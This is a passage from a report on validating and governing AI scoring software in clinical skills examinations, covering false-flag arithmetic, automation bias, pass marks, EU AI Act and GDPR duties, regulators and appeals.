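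The school can then switch off comments on any step where too many are wrong, and tell trainees that getting no comment on that step doesn't mean they did it well. It should ask a teacher to watch any dangerous step that the software often passes. Since the audit can't show whether anyone learned, the school should also have some trainees repeat the procedure a few weeks later without the software, in front of an examiner who watches from a different angle than the camera did. Velicki and colleagues say the critical educational test is how trainees perform after guidance is removed. Trainees who do well on camera but badly in front of that examiner have learned to pass the software's checks.

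## Bringing a tool into a training programme

The safest way to introduce scoring software is to start where its mistakes affect nobody, and to give it more influence only when the evidence supports the next step. The table sets out four stages. A school can stop at any of them, since software that helps trainees practise need not be used in examinations.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter it | Who is responsible | What would stop it |
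|---|---|---|---|
| Silent scoring: the software scores beside examiners, and nobody acts on its marks | A trial on a few recordings, and written targets for agreement | Head of the skills laboratory | The software fails in more than 5% of sessions, or disturbs the examination |
| Practice feedback | Step-by-step agreement with reference marks, and an audit of comments against video | Teacher in charge of the course | The software passes a staged dangerous error, or its scores rise while examiners see no improvement |
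| Second reader: the software flags cases for a person to review | Flags that find inadequate performances examiners passed, at a workload reviewers can manage | Chief examiner | Reviewers uphold false flags in test cases, or one group of trainees gets far more false flags |
| Part in pass or fail decisions | Consistent results across days, manikins and groups of trainees, a separate pass mark, a tested appeals process and legal clearance | Examination board | Missed safety errors exceed the agreed limit, or the supplier changes the model and the school has not revalidated it |

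The person responsible should be able to switch the software off without asking the supplier. The requirements increase at each stage because more depends on the consequences of using the score, which Kane's framework calls the implications inference.

The Ruijin Hospital study came close to silent scoring, but its software also ran the test, so the nurses weren't taking their usual examination. A school's silent trial should leave the examination unchanged. The system failed in 10 of 95 sessions, and Jiang and colleagues want the failure rate below 5% before anyone expands its use. A school would need 59 sessions in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

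Examiners shouldn't see the software's marks at this stage either. If they learn that it marks sterile technique harshly, they may start to do the same, and agreement will rise even though the software's marking hasn't improved.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose 200 trainees take a catheter station and 20 of them perform inadequately. The software has a specificity of 90%, so it flags 18 of the 20 and misses 2. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it passes 144 of the 180 adequate trainees and flags the other 36. Reviewers therefore receive 54 cases, and two-thirds of them are false alarms. (Many medical texts use the two terms the other way round, so a school should check which meaning a supplier intends.)

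The same software produces very different results in stronger and weaker cohorts.

| Inadequate trainees, out of 200 | Correct flags | False flags | Cases to review | Share of flags that are correct | Inadequate trainees missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 38 | 47 | 19% | 1 |
| 20 | 18 | 36 | 54 | 33% | 2 |
| 60 | 54 | 28 | 82 | 66% | 6 |
| 100 | 90 | 20 | 110 | 82% | 10 |

In a weaker cohort, each flag is more likely to be right, but reviewers have more work and the software misses more people. A supplier that reports that 82% of flags are correct may have got that figure by testing the software on beginners. The table also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across cohorts, but they may differ because a weak cohort probably makes more obvious mistakes.

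Reviewing the 54 flagged trainees at ten minutes each takes nine hours, compared with about 33 hours for all 200. The school saves those 24 hours only if nobody watches the 146 trainees without flags, two of whom are inadequate. Checking a random 15 of the 146 would have only about a one in five chance of finding at least one of them. For a procedure that can injure a patient, an examiner should therefore mark everyone, and the reviews would add to that work.

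False flags also accumulate across stations. If software with the same sensitivity scored ten stations and its errors were independent, 89% of the trainees who performed adequately at every station would get at least one false flag. A school could review only the stations with essential safety steps, or require better sensitivity before adding more stations.

If reviewers correctly dismiss 90% of the false flags, about 4 of the 36 wrongly flagged trainees will still fail. If reviewers uphold half of the false flags because the software's results look certain, 18 will fail. The school should also release everybody's results together, so that no trainee can infer from a delay that the software flagged her.

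### A second reader at Hallym

Park and colleagues propose a narrower rule, in which a case goes to review only when the examiner passes it and the software flags it. Their instructors marked compression depth and chest recoil leniently and GPT-4o marked them strictly, so the two might correct each other. Park and colleagues did not test this rule, but their published percentages and confidence intervals show roughly how it would have affected their 110 learners.

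| | Compression depth | Chest recoil |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate learners whom the live instructors passed | 24 | 49 |
| Cases sent for review | 45 | 51 |
| Of these, inadequate according to the manikin's sensors | 15 | 30 |
| Of these, adequate | 30 | 21 |

The rule would have sent more than 40% of learners to review for each item. Reviewers would have reassessed about 60% of the inadequate learners whom the instructors had passed, but this would have helped only if they judged correctly. When the Hallym instructors watched the videos, they still passed 25 of the 46 learners with inadequate depth and 40 of the 65 with poor recoil. The sensors could settle each case at once, but a school that has them doesn't need GPT-4o to judge depth or recoil. A second reader would be more useful for steps such as sterile technique, which the Hallym checklist did not include.

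The rule also covers disagreements in only one direction. The sensors showed adequate depth for four learners whom the instructor failed and GPT-4o passed, but the rule would not have sent any of them for review. A fair rule would require a review of every disagreement that could change a result, whichever scorer was stricter.

### Why a reviewer may not catch the mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. A reviewer with this bias may accept a wrong mark, or may stop looking for errors that the software hasn't flagged. Several features of marking encourage it. Most of the software's marks are right, so checking them seems wasteful. The software's written reason for a mark influences what the reviewer looks for, and it can be plausible but false. Reviewers may also be able to approve a mark with one click but have to explain any change.

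Evidence from clinical examinations is thin because most studies have had examiners and software score separately. These studies show how often the two agree, but not what an examiner does after seeing the software's mark. Park and colleagues cite breast screening, where they say AI-assisted double reading has improved detection. That is encouraging, but screening programmes later learn which patients had cancer, while schools rarely learn which trainees they wrongly passed.

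Requiring a person to approve every score, as Shakur and colleagues describe at UT Southwestern, doesn't guarantee a careful review. An evaluator who spends 30 seconds approving the scores for a 15-minute recording can read the software's reasons but can't catch a scoring error that she would see only by watching the video.

Reviewers can also trust software too little, as Rogers and colleagues warn about their own checker. If two in three flags are false, reviewers may learn to dismiss all of them, including the 18 correct ones in the catheter example.

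A school can reduce both problems by designing the review in this way:

1. Give the case to a reviewer who didn't mark the trainee in the examination, because the first examiner may defend her own mark.
2. Have the reviewer watch the recording and enter her marks before she sees anyone else's. The system should save these marks so that she can't quietly alter them.
3. Show her the software's marks and reasons only afterwards. If she changes a mark, she should point to the moment in the recording that persuaded her.
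4. Mix some cases without flags into her list and don't say which they are. Adding 26 to the 54 flagged cases would bring the reviewing time to a little over 13 hours.
5. Include staged recordings with false software marks, and count how many she corrects. If she corrects most of them when she scores first but few when she sees the software's marks first, the school has measured the bias in its own staff.

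This takes much longer than approving marks on a screen. A school that can't spare the time should use the software only for practice feedback, because a quick approval adds little protection and makes the result look better checked than it is.

### A pass mark for machine scores

Many schools set an OSCE pass mark by borderline regression, which fits a line to trainees' checklist scores and overall ratings. The pass mark therefore depends on how examiners use the checklist and doesn't carry over to software that uses it differently.

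In this invented example, the software is more generous than the examiners to weak trainees and separates them less clearly from strong ones.

| Examiner's overall rating | Predicted examiner score | Predicted software score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear fail | 50 | 68 |
| Borderline | 60 | 72 |
| Pass | 70 | 76 |
| Good | 80 | 80 |

The examiners' pass mark is 60. If the school applied it to the software's scores, a student rated a clear fail would typically score 68 and pass. The school should fit a new line to the software's scores and the examiners' ratings from silent scoring, which gives a pass mark of 72.

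A new pass mark corrects for the software's generous scoring, but the software still separates students less than the examiners do. Each step in the rating is worth ten points on the examiners' scores and only four on the software's, so a four-point error in the software's score would be as large as the difference between borderline and clear fail. The ratings also need to come from people who haven't seen the software's marks. If the software supplied both the score and the rating, the pass mark would not reflect an expert's view of acceptable performance.

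Schools can send trainees who score near the pass mark to a human reviewer. In the Oxford virtual reality study, Rogers and colleagues used a zone of two points either side of the pass mark. One student's original marks put her 4.1 points below the pass mark, outside the zone. Correcting the examiner errors that the checker found moved her to 1.3 points below, which would have qualified her for a review. Correcting every known error moved her just above the pass mark.

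A two-point review zone would be far too narrow for the Ruijin system, whose scores could differ from an examiner's by about nine points even on the more favourable reading of its results. With a nine-point zone, about two-thirds of the nurses would need a human reviewer if the pass mark were 80, and about 8% if it were 60. How much examiner time software can safely save therefore depends heavily on where the pass mark falls.

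### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for permitted systems that it classes as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the amended law, shows that the high-risk list includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, even when a school uses the results to steer learning. That wording seems to cover practice feedback as well as examinations.

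The European Commission interprets the high-risk class more narrowly in its examples. Its *Education and vocational training* page includes software that proposes grades counting towards a final evaluation, and a learning assistant whose reports help a teacher decide end-of-term grades. It excludes a pronunciation tool if only the students use its feedback. Practice software for catheterisation could therefore become high-risk when a teacher starts using its scores to decide grades. The school should decide in advance who can see practice scores and write the rule down.

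A second reader is harder to classify. The European Commission exempts a tool that compares an instructor's grades with her earlier pattern and flags anomalies for a person to investigate. Software that watches the video and scores the trainee again does more than flag anomalies, so it may not qualify. The exemption also never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. A school should plan for the high-risk rules unless its lawyers advise otherwise.

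Because new nurses and residents are employees, tools that assess them may fall under another entry, which covers systems that monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of people at work (Future of Life Institute, *Annex III*). A hospital can't avoid the rules by labelling the assessment as staff training.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates from which the main high-risk requirements apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, which include education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that falls under EU product safety law. A system already in service before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. State universities should check whether they count as public authorities. Replacing the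 underlying model might count as a significant change, which is another reason to record every version.

One of the coming duties is human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or reverse its output. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since reviewers who know about the bias can still show it. The test with false software marks would give a school better evidence that its oversight works.

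Under the Act, a school that builds its own scorer from a general model can become the system's legal provider, with the developer's obligations, if the scorer counts as a high-risk use. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that the original company need not hand over its documentation if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A school should therefore check the model's terms before it starts building.

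Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has also banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Software may therefore check a transcript for whether the trainee acknowledged the patient's worry, but rating the trainee's anxiety from her voice would probably break the law. Reading distress in the face of the actor playing the patient might too, because the actor is also at work. Schools should check communication tools for such features, which suppliers may call "empathy" or "confidence" scores.

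### Recordings and data protection

A recording that identifies a trainee is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which still applies alongside the AI Act. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and a fail in a final examination could easily count as one. Having a reviewer approve every mark without watching the recordings is therefore a weak legal defence, and it does little to catch marking errors.

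The school needs to know where each part of the recording goes. The video may stay on the school's computers while a transcript goes to an outside company. The contract should specify who can see the material, when the company must delete it and whether the company may train models on it. The school can also record less. At Hallym, the researchers kept learners' faces out of the picture, which suits chest compressions but would prevent anyone from judging eye contact.

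Testing for unfairness requires some of the most sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability. The amended Act allows providers and deployers to use such data to detect bias only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, delete it after use, and not share it with other parties. Schools that want to combine results on small groups may therefore have to share counts instead of recordings.

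### Professional regulators

General AI law does not determine whether a nursing or medical regulator will accept a result that software helped to produce. In the NMC's Test of Competence, for example, a high total score from software could not override an examiner's red flag.

Before the software affects any pass or fail decision, the school should ask its regulator in writing whether the software may contribute to a mark, whether an examiner must watch every performance, and what records an inspector would want to see. A school that already has permission to use AI in teaching still needs to ask. If the regulator won't give a clear answer, the school should keep the software at a stage where it doesn't affect these decisions.

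### Consent, appeals and what trainees hear

The participants at Ruijin and Hallym volunteered and signed consent forms. A trainee in a compulsory examination is less free to refuse, because refusing might keep her off the register. The school should therefore separate the recording's required use in the examination from optional uses, such as adding it to the school's reference set. It should ask permission for the optional uses, let trainees refuse without penalty, and explain how to withdraw later. It should also count the refusals, because the remaining recordings may not represent the whole cohort.

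Before the first recording, the school should tell trainees which steps the software scores, which it can't detect, who will watch the video, and who makes the decision. The school should also give error rates in plain numbers, such as "about two of every three flags are wrong".

Satisfaction surveys can't replace this information. At Ruijin, 50 of the 79 nurses who answered a questionnaire trusted the system's accuracy and reliability, and 51 said it helped reduce their nervousness. But the researchers sent the questionnaire only to the 85 nurses whose tests ran without failure, and the ten whose tests broke down might have answered differently.

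For an appeal, a new examiner should score the recording without seeing the earlier marks, then compare the two sets of marks. The school needs to keep the recording, the exact wording of the form, the model version, the software's explanations and any changes a reviewer made until the time for appeals has passed. Shakur and colleagues' platform stores most of these automatically. Trainees should have the same right to appeal when only people marked them, since examiners also make factual mistakes.

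Appeals will mostly reveal errors that hurt trainees, because almost nobody appeals against an undeserved pass. To look for inadequate trainees whom the software passed, like the two in the catheter example, the school has to have examiners rescore a sample of passes each year.
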